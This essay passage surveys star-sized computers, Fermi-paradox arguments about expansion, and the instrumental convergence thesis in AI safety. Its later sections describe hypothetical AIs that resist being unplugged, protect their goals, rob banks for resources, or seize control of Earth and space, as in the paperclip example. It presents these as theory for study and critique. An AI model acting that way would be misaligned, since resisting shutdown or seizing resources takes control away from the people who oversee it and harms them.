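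Sandberg concluded that a Jupiter-sized computer would be "tough" to build and an asteroid-sized one "far easier". But he also pointed out that the best size depends on the "figure of merit", meaning what the computer should be good at. Bigger is always better if only total capacity matters, but the speed of light sets a maximum size if the parts have to stay synchronised, as they might in a single quick mind. So physics limits every mind regardless of its motives, but predicting which design a mind would choose requires knowing something about those motives.

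### Bradbury's nested shells

Bradbury proposed solving the heat problem by spreading the computer out around the star. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) told the Extropian list that planet-sized computers were "obsolete". He argued that an object the size of Jupiter would melt if it took in all of a star's power, and that a fairly solid one would waste most of its energy pumping coolant. He called his alternative a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls, because he thought an idea needs a "cool name" to become popular.

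The innermost shell of a Matrioshka brain collects starlight, computes with it and radiates the waste heat outward. The next shell, which is larger and cooler, runs on that heat and passes its own waste heat to the shell beyond it, and each further shell does the same. The cooler shells have to be bigger because a cold surface radiates little heat per square metre. Bradbury wanted each shell made of whatever computronium works best at its temperature, from about 3,000 kelvin near the star to about 10 kelvin at the edge. *Reversible computing & MBrains*, a mailing-list message from December 1999, puts the last shell at or slightly above the temperature of the cosmic microwave background (about 2.7 kelvin), the faint radiation that fills space.

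In a manuscript from the same year, Bradbury put the power supply at about 10^26 watts and the building material at about 10^26 kilograms, roughly 17 times the mass of the Earth. He told the list that a single shell might use about 30 percent of the star's energy, while the nested design might use 80 to 90 percent. He claimed that the machine would have 10^15 to 10^16 times the thought capacity of the human population. He was proposing to SETI researchers that a structure they knew as a habitat could be a computer, and he said the idea would be discussed that summer at Bioastronomy '99, a conference in Hawaii on life in the universe.

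Bradbury complained in the manuscript that people who write about extraterrestrials project human traits onto them. *Imagining the Alien* (Djorgovski, 2026) makes much the same complaint. Bradbury's remedy was to start from the laws of physics and ask how quickly a civilization would approach the limits they set. This avoids assuming human bodies or technology, but still assumes that a civilization will keep approaching those limits, a tendency that may also be a human trait.

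### What the Sun could pay for

The usual way to estimate the capacity of such a machine is Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states of its memory become one. The entropy, or disorder, that the memory loses has to turn up somewhere else, and it leaves as heat. The least energy this can take is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature at which the computer gets rid of the heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this comes to 2.9×10^-21 joules. The Sun puts out 3.8×10^26 watts, that is, 3.8×10^26 joules every second. Dividing the one by the other gives about 1.3×10^47 erasures a second.

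*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) estimates that real computers give off orders of magnitude more waste heat than this minimum. But the minimum applies only to erasing information, so a computer made of reversible steps, like the ones Margolus studied, might avoid most of the heat. Wright replies that such a machine would still make errors, and correcting them would also generate entropy.

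The energy needed to erase a bit also falls with temperature. At 10 kelvin it is only 9.6×10^-23 joules, so the same starlight can power thirty times as many erasures as at 300 kelvin. *Slysh haloes* (2026), a paper on the signals that very cold computers would give off, presents temperature as a choice between speed and efficiency. More energy allows faster processing, but a society with a fixed amount of energy will complete more operations over its lifetime if it computes at low temperatures.

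The cold option requires far more material. To radiate the same power at a thirtieth of the temperature, a sphere needs 900 times the radius and 810,000 times the surface area. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take about one Earth mass of material. A shell of the same thickness at 10 kelvin would have more mass than the Sun.

### Why nesting adds so little

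Wright's 2023 paper works out what an ideal Dyson sphere could compute. For a star with power output L and surface temperature T*, surrounded by a sphere with an outer temperature T, the maximum number of erasures a second is

r = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

The last factor is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into useful work. For a sphere at 300 kelvin around a star at 6,000 kelvin, it is 95 percent.

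The factor of 4/3 is consistent with Landauer's principle, even though it means that erasures take only three quarters of the usual minimum energy. Wright explains that the usual minimum applies to a small amount of heat leaving at one fixed temperature. If a radiator instead starts out cold and warms up as heat flows in, the first heat leaves at low temperatures, where erasures take less energy, and only the last leaves at the full temperature T. Over the whole process, the radiation carries away 4/3 as much entropy as it would if all the heat had left at T. With this factor and the Carnot efficiency included, the limit on computation powered by the Sun at 300 kelvin rises from 1.3×10^47 to about 1.7×10^47 erasures a second.

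The same formula implies that nested shells compute no faster than the outermost shell would alone. Multiplied out, it makes the computing rate proportional to 1/T − 1/T*, so only the temperatures at the two ends matter. Suppose a shell at 1,000 kelvin sits inside another at 300, around a star at 6,000. The inner shell contributes 1/1,000 − 1/6,000 and the outer one 1/300 − 1/1,000. The 1/1,000 cancels, so although the inner shell does about a quarter of the computing, the total is what the outer shell could do alone. If the engines that supply the power are less than ideal, the extra shell lowers the total. Even with perfect engines it adds overheads, such as navigation and collecting energy, so Wright concludes that Matrioshka brains are not the best way to compute.

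The cancellation happens because an ideal computer's operations need less energy as it gets colder. If each operation instead needs a fixed amount of energy well above Landauer's minimum, whatever the temperature, then reusing the heat does allow more computation. Wright calculates that five shells at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvin could together do 3.56 times as much work as the star's output would seem to allow. This breaks no physical law, because each shell turns the work it extracts back into heat and passes it on. Today's computers use far more than the minimum energy. Bradbury's design therefore makes some sense for a civilization with inefficient hardware, but not for the one he had in mind, which has reached the limits of physics.

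Wright also finds that the best use of mass is generally a small, hot sphere. A builder with only a little material should put it as close to the star as it can survive, because the stronger light more than makes up for the lower efficiency. Once the sphere catches most of the starlight, extra mass can only make it larger and colder, and doubling the computing rate takes sixteen times the mass.

A second star like the first would immediately double the rate of computing, so a mind that wanted unlimited computing would soon gain more by going to other stars than by enlarging its sphere. A mind with modest needs could stop at a small sphere or never build one, and Wright's calculation applies equally to both minds.

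### From watts to minds

Recent work has turned these energy budgets into estimates of how much thinking they could support. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, multiplies three quantities:

C = f × P × η

P is a civilization's total power, f is the share of it that goes to computing, and η is the number of operations its hardware performs per joule. For 2026 hardware running AI workloads, Sharma takes η to be 10^12 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per joule. A Type II civilization that put its star's entire output into computing would then get 3.8×10^38 operations a second. Sharma assumes that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^16 operations a second, a figure that could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. On that assumption, the civilization's computing would equal that of 3.8×10^22 brains.

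That is nearly five trillion brains for every person now alive. Bradbury's claim is still 200 to 2,000 times higher, so it would require hardware that much more efficient than today's. Such an improvement would be large but would not break any physical law. Landauer's limit at 300 kelvin allows about 3.5×10^20 bit operations per joule, but one floating-point operation involves many bit operations, so there is less room for improvement than this figure suggests.

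Sharma calls Landauer's limit a ceiling, not a target, and describes everything beyond Type I as a thought experiment. *From Earthbound to Stars* (2025) goes further, using Landauer's principle to calculate upper bounds for Matrioshka brains made of various materials. It also projects a date close to other forecasts of around 2250, which are based on trends in silicon wafer and microprocessor production. This is Kardashev's method applied to chip production instead of energy use, and it depends just as heavily on growth continuing.

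In Sharma's equation, physics limits η and the star limits P, but f, the share of power used for computing, is a choice. Data centres used about 0.24 percent of the energy that humanity consumed in 2024, and people used most of the rest for other things they wanted, such as food, heating and transport. The equation describes a Matrioshka brain when P is a star's entire output and f is 100 percent. Those values would suit a mind that wanted as much computation as possible, as soon as possible, and had no other use for the energy, but thermodynamics gives no reason to choose them.

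In 1979 Dyson described a form of life that would alternate between activity and hibernation, spending a fixed fraction of its remaining energy in each cycle and thinking more slowly as the universe cooled. It could therefore have an unlimited number of thoughts on a finite store of energy. The scheme works only if the universe cools forever, which cosmologists now doubt, but it shows that a mind that wanted to think forever might not want all the energy of a star.

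A writer who expects an AI to turn planets into computers therefore has to find the motive outside these calculations. Bradbury came close to admitting this in 2002. He thought the best kind of computronium would depend on the problem, so nobody could settle the design without a theory of "what advanced intelligences want to think about". He did not expect anyone to have such a theory until after the singularity.

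## Why did an empty sky make expansion look normal?

The physics of star-sized computers does not explain why anyone would want one. Another debate within SETI produced an argument that seemed to remove the need to answer that question. It starts from the fact that no aliens appear to have come here.

### Hart's settlers and Tipler's machines

Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. The puzzle behind his question, now called the Fermi paradox, is why nobody has seen aliens if they are common and able to spread.

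In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart built an argument on what he called Fact A, the absence of aliens on Earth today. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, lists the four explanations Hart considered: interstellar travel may be impossible, aliens may choose not to explore, they may not have had time to get here, or they may have visited in the past. Hart rejected all four and concluded that humanity has the only technological civilization in the Galaxy.

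Hart easily rejected lack of time as an explanation. According to Gizmodo, he calculated that ships flying at a tenth of the speed of light, and setting off again as soon as they arrived, would cross the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or two million if each colony first took time to establish itself. The Galaxy is more than ten billion years old. Hart also argued that a sociological explanation, in which civilizations choose not to expand, would have to hold for every civilization at all times.

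In his 1980 paper "Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist", the physicist Frank Tipler replaced the settlers with self-copying von Neumann probes. He assumed rockets no better than those of his day and machines about as intelligent as humans. He estimated that these probes could explore or colonise the Galaxy in less than 300 million years, advancing at an average of only about 100 kilometres a second.

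Carl Sagan and the physicist William Newman disagreed. In 1981 they modelled settlement as a slow diffusion in which only well-populated worlds send out ships. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) summarises their argument that a civilization has to keep its population growth low to last a long time, and that one with low growth has little reason to settle the next star. Filling the Galaxy could then take longer than the Galaxy has existed. In a 1983 reply to Tipler, Sagan and Newman added that self-copying probes would be so dangerous and hard to control that nobody would build them.

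Hart's answer about choice also applies to Sagan and Newman. Their argument required every civilization to show restraint, because a single exception would fill the Galaxy with probes. In 2014 Wright and others called this kind of mistake the "monocultural fallacy". Dyson had relied on the same point in 1966, when his argument needed only one extravagant society in a million.

### What silence can tell us

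The argument draws its force from large numbers. If each of N civilizations has an independent chance p of expanding without limit, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Chance that any one civilization expands (p) | N = 1 | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |

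If nobody has filled the Galaxy, then p and N probably don't have values that give nearly 100 percent. So either there are few civilizations or few of them expand, and we can't tell which from the silence alone. Hart and Tipler assumed expansion was likely and concluded that there are no other civilizations. Someone who already believes civilizations are common should instead conclude from the same silence that expansion is rare.

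The empty sky is an odd basis for thinking that expansion is normal, since it is, if anything, evidence against a universe full of expanding civilizations. But the Fermi paradox is only a paradox to people who already expect expansion, so each new statement of it repeated that expectation. It also put the burden of proof on anyone who thought that aliens might stay at home. They had to explain why every civilization did, even though nobody had to show that a typical one would leave.

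Ellery argues that humans are developing self-replicating machines and that, because humans are not special, the same must be true of "any technologically savvy species elsewhere". He is generalizing from a single species, which has not yet launched a self-replicating probe.

Researchers also question how empty the sky is. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, calculate that a civilization travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the Galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. They accept that one such civilization would be enough for the argument, but call Hart and Tipler's inference flawed because people have barely begun to search systematically for probes or traces of past visits. Freitas similarly pointed out in 1985 that there is no formal paradox unless aliens would certainly launch probes, the probes would be in the solar system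 now, and humans would have noticed them.

### Selection at the frontier

Sagan and Newman had another reason to expect restraint. They argued that warlike civilizations destroy themselves once they have the weapons to do so, and that the survivors are "precisely those least likely to engage in aggressive galactic imperialism". Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, quotes this as an example of astronomers relying on intuitive theories of society. He thought economics could do better, and he offered a selection argument for the opposite conclusion.

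1. Colonists differ in what they value, or their values change as they spread.
2. Each colony is free to act on its own values, and its descendants tend to keep them.
3. An empty star goes to whoever arrives first, because nobody can enforce a property claim on it from light-years away.
4. Colonists who move on sooner, or fly faster, reach more of the empty stars.
5. Their descendants start from farther out and do the same. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier are those that travel at the highest average speed they can sustain.

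In an example with invented numbers, two kinds of colonist travel in hops of ten light-years at a tenth of the speed of light, so each flight takes a century. Patient colonists spend 900 years at a star before they send out the next ships, and hasty ones spend 100. After 10,000 years the patient colonists have spread 100 light-years and the hasty ones 500, so the hasty ones' region has 125 times the volume. The hasty colonists reach most of the stars first even if the patient ones outnumbered them a thousand to one at the start.

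Hanson put this mathematically. Let x be the distance between one colony and the next, and T the time from one landing to the next. Let G be the number of ships a colony launches, divided by the number that must set out for one to survive the journey. Colonists at the frontier then behave as if they were solving

maximise x / T, subject to G ≥ 1

If G were greater than 1, some colonists could leave a little earlier with fewer ships, pull ahead of the others and still not die out. Competition therefore pushes G down to 1, so at the very edge only one of the ships that leave a star survives to found another colony. This can happen even if the original colonists wanted nothing like it.

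Unlike Dyson's Malthusian premise, this argument gives a reason to expect expansion even if most people, or most aliens, have no interest in it. But the expansion it predicts differs from Dyson's, because the frontier colonists take what they can use quickly and move on. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Building a shell around a star might take too long to be worth it, and colonists left behind would be in a hurry to catch up. In Hanson's model, a wave of colonists could therefore have passed through this part of the Galaxy long ago and left most of the starlight unused. Selection for speed favours those who take up more space, but that is only one part of the expansionist assumption, and it doesn't imply that they will use all the energy and matter they pass.

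Hanson also says his assumptions are not the only reasonable ones. He leaves out slower waves of colonists with different values, and calls for more work on property rights and other ways colonies might coordinate.

The acknowledgements in the July 1998 paper help show how the idea spread. Hanson thanks Tipler and Newman, who had been on opposite sides of the SETI debate, and Bostrom, Sandberg and Leitl, who were all from the circle around the Extropian mailing list. Bostrom therefore knew of this argument about colonists sixteen years before he published *Superintelligence*. This is better evidence of a connection than a shared mailing list, but it doesn't show that his case about AI depended on the argument.

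### Six hours of sunlight

Fifteen years later, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), two researchers at Bostrom's institute, extended the Fermi paradox to other galaxies in *Eternity in six hours*. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature can do and automate any task humans can perform. These assumptions let them posit self-copying machines and AI.

Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which power machines that mine the planet and turn its material into more solar collectors. It assumes that a third of the sunlight becomes usable energy, that a tenth of that energy lifts material off the planet, and that each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit. The new collectors power more mining, so the work speeds up, and Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of the loss in the last four. Armstrong and Sandberg credit an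 unpublished analysis by Bradbury as the inspiration for this part and cite Dyson's 1960 paper for the sphere. By the standard used earlier, the credit and the citation count as documented influence on people writing about intelligent machines.

The collectors then power launchers that send probes straight to other galaxies. In the version with fusion rockets, each 15-tonne probe carries a 30-gram self-copying machine at 80 percent of the speed of light. Two probes go to each of about 760 million galaxies. At the efficiencies Armstrong and Sandberg assumed, launching them all would take the Sun's entire output for six hours. If the machine had to weigh 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output. The estimate is also sensitive to the amount of dust between galaxies and to rocket efficiency, which Armstrong and Sandberg consider the weakest parts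 of the design.

Up to this point they were showing only that the project is possible. They then offered five reasons why a civilization might attempt it:

- some groups within it want to settle the universe;
- some want to escape from the majority;
- the majority sends probes first, to stop either of these;
- spreading out protects a civilization from disasters;
- taking the universe first prevents rivals from taking it.

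Armstrong and Sandberg concluded that there are strong reasons to expect "any technological civilisation" with the resources of a star or more to launch such a project. This is a much stronger claim than their paradox needs, since it requires only that some civilizations would. Some of the reasons don't require using many resources. For example, a civilization worried about rivals could station what they call police probes in every galaxy and otherwise leave the stars alone.

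They also disagreed with Hanson about selection. He had imagined many short hops, with a chance for values to change at each one. If probes fly directly to their targets, there may be no more than two steps between the original civilization and its most distant colony. Selection has little effect over two generations, so the colonies will probably have the values of whoever launched the first probes. *Space races*, which builds on the same long-range model, likewise notes that internal competition might lead to different strategies when there are few generations.

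### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses expansion to explain why humanity exists so early in the universe's history. It assumes that life has to pass through several very unlikely stages, or "hard steps", before it produces a civilization. With n hard steps, the chance of getting through all of them within a time t is proportional to t^n. The paper's middle estimate for n is 6, which means that a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another has a million times the chance of producing a civilization. Many stars will far outlive the Sun, so unless there are few hard steps and habitable planets are short-lived, more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear later than today.

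Their explanation is that there is a deadline. "Grabby" civilizations expand in all directions at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. Once they have filled the universe, a civilization like the human one can no longer arise in empty space. The model has three parameters, which Hanson and colleagues estimated from data:

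- the number of hard steps, from the timing of major events in the Earth's history;
- how often grabby civilizations appear, by treating the present as a typical date for one to begin;
- their speed, from the fact that nobody sees them. They must travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, because slower ones would usually be visible long before they arrived.

With these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and humanity's descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

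Critics have forcefully challenged the model's hard-steps assumption, as Kipping (2026) notes in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expansion has to be visible, suggesting that machines could spread without using energy on the scale of a galaxy.

Hanson and colleagues claim little about a typical civilization, and this matters most for predictions about AI. They write that there may be "only a tiny chance" that any one civilization keeps expanding, but that the few exceptions could have a vastly disproportionate impact. Assuming that civilizations which don't expand last a million years on average, they calculate that the chance of a civilization becoming grabby must be below about one in ten thousand for us to expect that even one other has ever existed in this galaxy. For us to expect one that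 is active now, the chance must be below about one in ten million.

Kipping's model leaves out hard steps and uses only the rate at which self-spreading technologies appear, the speed at which they spread, and the earliest date they can start. If they spread at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full by now if one galaxy in a million had ever launched one. If each galaxy had produced ten thousand civilizations, only one civilization in ten billion would need to have done so.

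Kipping also explains why the empty sky is weaker evidence than it looks. In his model, a region that the technology has reached no longer produces observers like humans, so any such observers will find their own region empty, whether the rest of the universe is empty or nearly full. The conclusion to draw from this depends on disputed rules for reasoning about one's own existence. One rule gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers, and by Kipping's rough estimate it favours a universe about 63 percent full.

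### Civilizations that stop

Several replies question whether expansion would continue. In 2009 Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed a "sustainability solution" to the Fermi paradox. Drawing on the problems of growth on Earth, they argued that exponential growth may not be sustainable on the scale of a galaxy either. Civilizations may therefore have grown slowly and never filled the Galaxy, or expanded and collapsed. On this view, Hart was wrong to assume in his calculation that long-lived civilizations keep growing fast.

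Ćirković has argued against what he calls the empire model, in which civilizations keep conquering new territory. In a 2008 paper he contrasted it with compact "city-states" that improve how efficiently they use what they have. He thought the city-state was the better model of an advanced civilization, particularly one that is no longer biological. The limits on very large computers offer some support for this, since a mind whose parts have to work closely together gains little from a colony a thousand light-years away.

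Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues tried to avoid assumptions about motives. In their model, ships have a limited range, stars move, and only some systems are suitable for settlement. They call this last condition the Aurora effect, after a Kim Stanley Robinson novel in which a seemingly habitable world turns out to be unsuitable. If ships can travel ten light-years and one system in ten is suitable, a colony will often have no suitable system within reach and must wait for the stars' motion to bring one closer. Their formula gives an average wait of about 140,000 years. This is very short compared with the age of the Galaxy, so a colony that lasts can still help fill it. If colonies typically die out sooner, they will leave fewer than one successor each on average, and settlement will fail.

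Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found that, for some values in between, the Galaxy reaches a steady state in which only some suitable systems are inhabited. Chance clusters of suitable systems can stay settled for a long time amid large empty regions. The Earth might lie in one of these empty regions, or settlers might have lived here so long ago that geology has erased the evidence. Fact A would then be compatible with a Galaxy that has many inhabitants.

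The replies vary in how well they apply to machines. Kipping points out that the Aurora effect is plausibly weaker for self-copying probes, which don't need a habitable planet. The sustainability solution and the empire argument concern what a civilization does with its capacity to grow, so they could apply to machines too. As answers to the Fermi paradox, both have the same weakness as Sagan and Newman's reply, because one empire among a million city-states could fill the Galaxy.

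### From one among many to one in particular

This weakness disappears when the question is about one particular AI, for which the relevant figures are in the table's N = 1 column. If one civilization in a thousand expands, a million civilizations will almost certainly include an expander, but the chance that any given one expands is still 0.1 percent. An argument that most advanced minds would settle for a city-state therefore hardly affects the Fermi paradox, but it would be a strong reason to expect a particular AI not to expand. Researchers who study the paradox dismiss such arguments because they allow exceptions, and a reader who does the same for AI will dismiss them too quickly.

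The weaker claim, that some will expand, is enough if a very large number of AI systems from different makers copy themselves, vary in their goals, and compete for resources that nobody controls. Whatever the typical system's goals were, the systems that spread fastest would make up more and more of the total, as in Hanson's model. That would be a reason to expect them to spread rapidly, but not to expect them to use every star they reached.

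But Hanson's conditions are hard to meet on Earth. A million copies of one model share the same goals, and because software can copy itself exactly, selection has less variation to act on. Computers and power stations have owners. Light crosses a distance equal to the Earth's diameter in about a twentieth of a second, so owners and governments can respond to a system that takes things without permission, which no one could do across light-years. The people who decide which systems to copy also select for what they want, which may include a willingness to stop when told. Hanson (2008) wrote that how our descendants treat their environment will depend on how strongly they coordinate. His argument about a frontier fits AI best once many systems are already spreading far from Earth, and by then the expansion it was supposed to predict has begun.

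Selection can't act on a single AI, or on a few under close supervision, because there is no population to select from. If each of five systems independently has a 1 percent chance of trying to expand without limit, the chance that at least one tries is about 5 percent. That could well justify expensive precautions, since even a small chance of catastrophe matters, but it isn't enough to predict that AI will expand. We would also need reason to think that these particular systems are likely to want to expand and that nobody could stop them.

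Armstrong and Sandberg's point about generations makes a single AI's goals even more important. If the AI could send probes directly to their destinations, its goals would largely determine what happened there, with little later competition to change them. Three of their five reasons to expand concern factions, so they wouldn't apply to an AI that had none. The other two, protection against disasters and fear of rivals, still could. But an AI that doubted it could control its copies would have the same reason not to expand that Sagan and Newman gave for never building self-copying probes. Whether an AI would expand depends on what it wants and what it expects its copies to do.

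## How does the argument that AI would seek resources work, and where does it need the cosmos?

The main argument that an AI would gather resources is meant to work even if nobody knows what the AI wants. Some means are useful for almost any goal, so a capable AI will probably pursue them whatever its goal is. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence, whose standard form comes from the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

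### A chess robot that robs banks

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a 2008 talk about the paper, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he used the example of a robot that plays chess.

He defines an intelligent system as one that tries to reach a goal by taking the actions most likely to reach it. He expects such a system to turn itself into the consistent, expected-utility-maximising agent of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in a circle, using up time and fuel for no gain. Rivals can also exploit such preferences. Markets and evolution remove only the inconsistencies that competitors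 are already exploiting, but a system that can rewrite its own code has a reason to look for all of them in advance.

A robot whose goal is to play chess will resist being unplugged, because it would then play no more chess. It will also protect its goal, because it would play less chess if someone changed the goal to include checkers. And it will want space, time, free energy and matter, because more of these would help with almost any goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces this last step to the claim that if the goal is good chess, and more resources help, the system should try to get more. Whether more resources do help depends on facts about chess and computers, and the answer could differ for another goal.

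*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) first argues that AI would seek resources without referring to space. A chess robot could use computing power to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors, which gives it a motive to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro then adds that "most resources are ultimately in space", so systems will want to explore space and get there before anyone else. The robot would still have a motive to rob banks if this premise about space were false.

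### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) built the argument on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. A system could therefore be brilliant at finding ways to count the grains of sand on a beach without ever asking whether the count was worthwhile. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely or equally easy to build into a machine.

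The instrumental convergence thesis concerns instrumental goals, which an agent has only as a means. Bostrom argues that some of these would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. (Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, points out that this "so" joins two claims that may need separate defences.) Bostrom discusses five:

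- **Self-preservation.** An agent that still exists later can work on its goal later.
- **Goal-content integrity.** A future self with different goals would not work on the present ones.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning leads to better decisions.
- **Technological perfection.** Better tools get more out of the same inputs.
- **Resource acquisition.** Matter and energy are the inputs.

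He allows exceptions. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. He also gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself for life and digests part of its brain. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would call those reasons a drive.

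Bostrom considers an objection to the last item on the list. People accumulate wealth largely to impress or outdo other people, so an AI with no social rivals might stop at whatever it needed to run its mind. He calls this "entirely unwarranted". With mature technology, an AI could turn raw matter and energy into almost anything it had a use for, such as faster computers, backups or defences, and such projects could easily consume more than one planet. Getting more resources would also become much easier. Once an AI could build a self-copying von Neumann probe, one successful launch would be enough to get it a large part of the observable universe.

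Bostrom argues that when expansion takes so little effort, it could be worthwhile even if the extra resources were only marginally useful. Even an AI whose goals concern only its home planet, for example, could use the rest of the cosmos to compute better ways of arranging that planet and to build ever stronger defences around it. He expects a sphere of infrastructure to grow at some fraction of the speed of light until the expansion of the universe carries everything else out of reach.

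Bostrom estimates that the sphere will grow at a rate roughly proportional to the square of the elapsed time, much as Kardashev had reasoned in 1971. This is only a resemblance, since anyone would reach the same result from the geometry of a growing sphere. Bostrom's references include nothing by Kardashev, Dyson or anyone else in SETI, but they do include an article from the Extropians' online magazine. He also thanks Armstrong and Sandberg, who the following year published their plan for reaching other galaxies.

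### Paperclips and the Riemann hypothesis

The best-known illustration is an AI that makes paperclips. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2003 conference paper, Bostrom imagined well-meaning programmers who mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of manufacturing paperclips. It then turns "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories, so the example included expansion into space from its first publication. The same paper lists von Neumann probes, as an application of molecular manufacturing, among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop, and cites Eric Drexler's 1986 book on nanotechnology. This suggests that the probe entered Bostrom's argument through nanotechnology at least as much as through astronomy.

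In March 2003, about five months before Bostrom's paper went online, Yudkowsky mentioned on the Extropian list an AI devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. He has since said that he thinks the idea was his, but the record does not show who had it first. The two men also draw different lessons from it. In Bostrom's story the programmers choose the wrong goal, while Yudkowsky says he meant an AI whose goal turns out so alien that tiny paperclip-shaped molecules happen to satisfy it best. Both versions rely on the same premise about resources.

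The other standard illustration is a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. In the version that Russell and Norvig's textbook credits to Minsky, the machine uses up the Earth to build computers. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, say only that it would want the resources people depend on. In the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, it converts the whole solar system into computronium. The machine's reasoning is the same in each version, but how much it takes depends on how much the writer thinks is available. Kardashev and Dyson had already supplied ideas about how much that could be.

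Minsky may have applied a cosmic scale to machine goals long before Bostrom's paperclip example. Longterm Wiki reproduces a recollection by Drexler, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired around 1990. Drexler recalls Minsky saying that a machine with some other task could have a subgoal of turning the resources of the universe into computers. But Drexler wrote this down some two decades later. Minsky had been at Byurakan with Kardashev and Dyson, but the recollection doesn't establish where he got the idea.

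Bostrom's 2012 paper adds a machine that calculates the decimals of pi. This machine always has a direct use for more hardware, because there is always another digit to compute. The Riemann machine has no such use once it has proved its theorem, so anyone who expects it to keep growing after that has to explain why.

### What the cosmic endowment adds

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated what he calls the cosmic endowment, the resources that a civilization starting from Earth could reach. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could get to about 6×10^18 stars before the expansion of the universe put the rest out of reach. At 99 percent of the speed of light, they could get to about 2×10^20. He then assumed that a Dyson sphere around each star would power computronium running close to Landauer's limit, which gives about 10^47 operations a second per star. A typical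 star shines for about 10^18 seconds, so the total across all the stars comes to at least 10^85 operations.

Here Bostrom cites Dyson's 1960 proposal by name, so Dyson's influence is documented. Like Bradbury before him, Bostrom adopts Dyson's engineering but not his Malthusian premise. In Bostrom's argument, the motive for seeking resources comes from instrumental convergence, and the cosmic endowment is only the amount of resources available.

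The amount of resources available can still change what an AI has reason to do. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and values each one equally. It can cooperate with people and get a tenth of the Earth's sunlight, or try to seize control and get either everything or nothing. If "everything" is all of the Earth's sunlight, the attempt makes sense only if it has more than a 10 percent chance of success. If "everything" is the output of 2×10^20 stars like the Sun, even one chance in 10^30 is enough.

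This calculation depends heavily on its assumptions, though. An AI that valued each extra paperclip less than the one before would be much less reckless. The comparison also assumes that a cooperative AI never gets a share of the stars. If people could credibly promise it a tenth of those as well, the threshold would go back up to 10 percent. So the endowment makes a peaceful settlement harder only if the AI would get no share of it by cooperating.

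### Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model

Before 2016 the case for convergence was mostly a matter of words and examples. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, a workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to give it some mathematics. They divide the universe into n regions, each of which is in some state s_i. At every step the agent allocates its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. Resources determine which actions are open to it, and actions can use up resources or produce more. The agent values the final outcome by adding up the regions:

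U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n)

The agent then chooses the feasible strategy with the highest total. We can think of region h as the place where people live. If U_h is the same for every possible state of h, the agent is indifferent to that region.

The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a plan that may need resources to start but eventually replaces them, as solar panels return the energy used to make them. Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in region h, h offers a cheap lunch, and the resources gained would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could with no outside resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then extracts resources from h, because leaving h alone would give up a gain elsewhere without preserving anything the agent values. The result still holds if the agent cares about h a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than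 the most it could lose in h.

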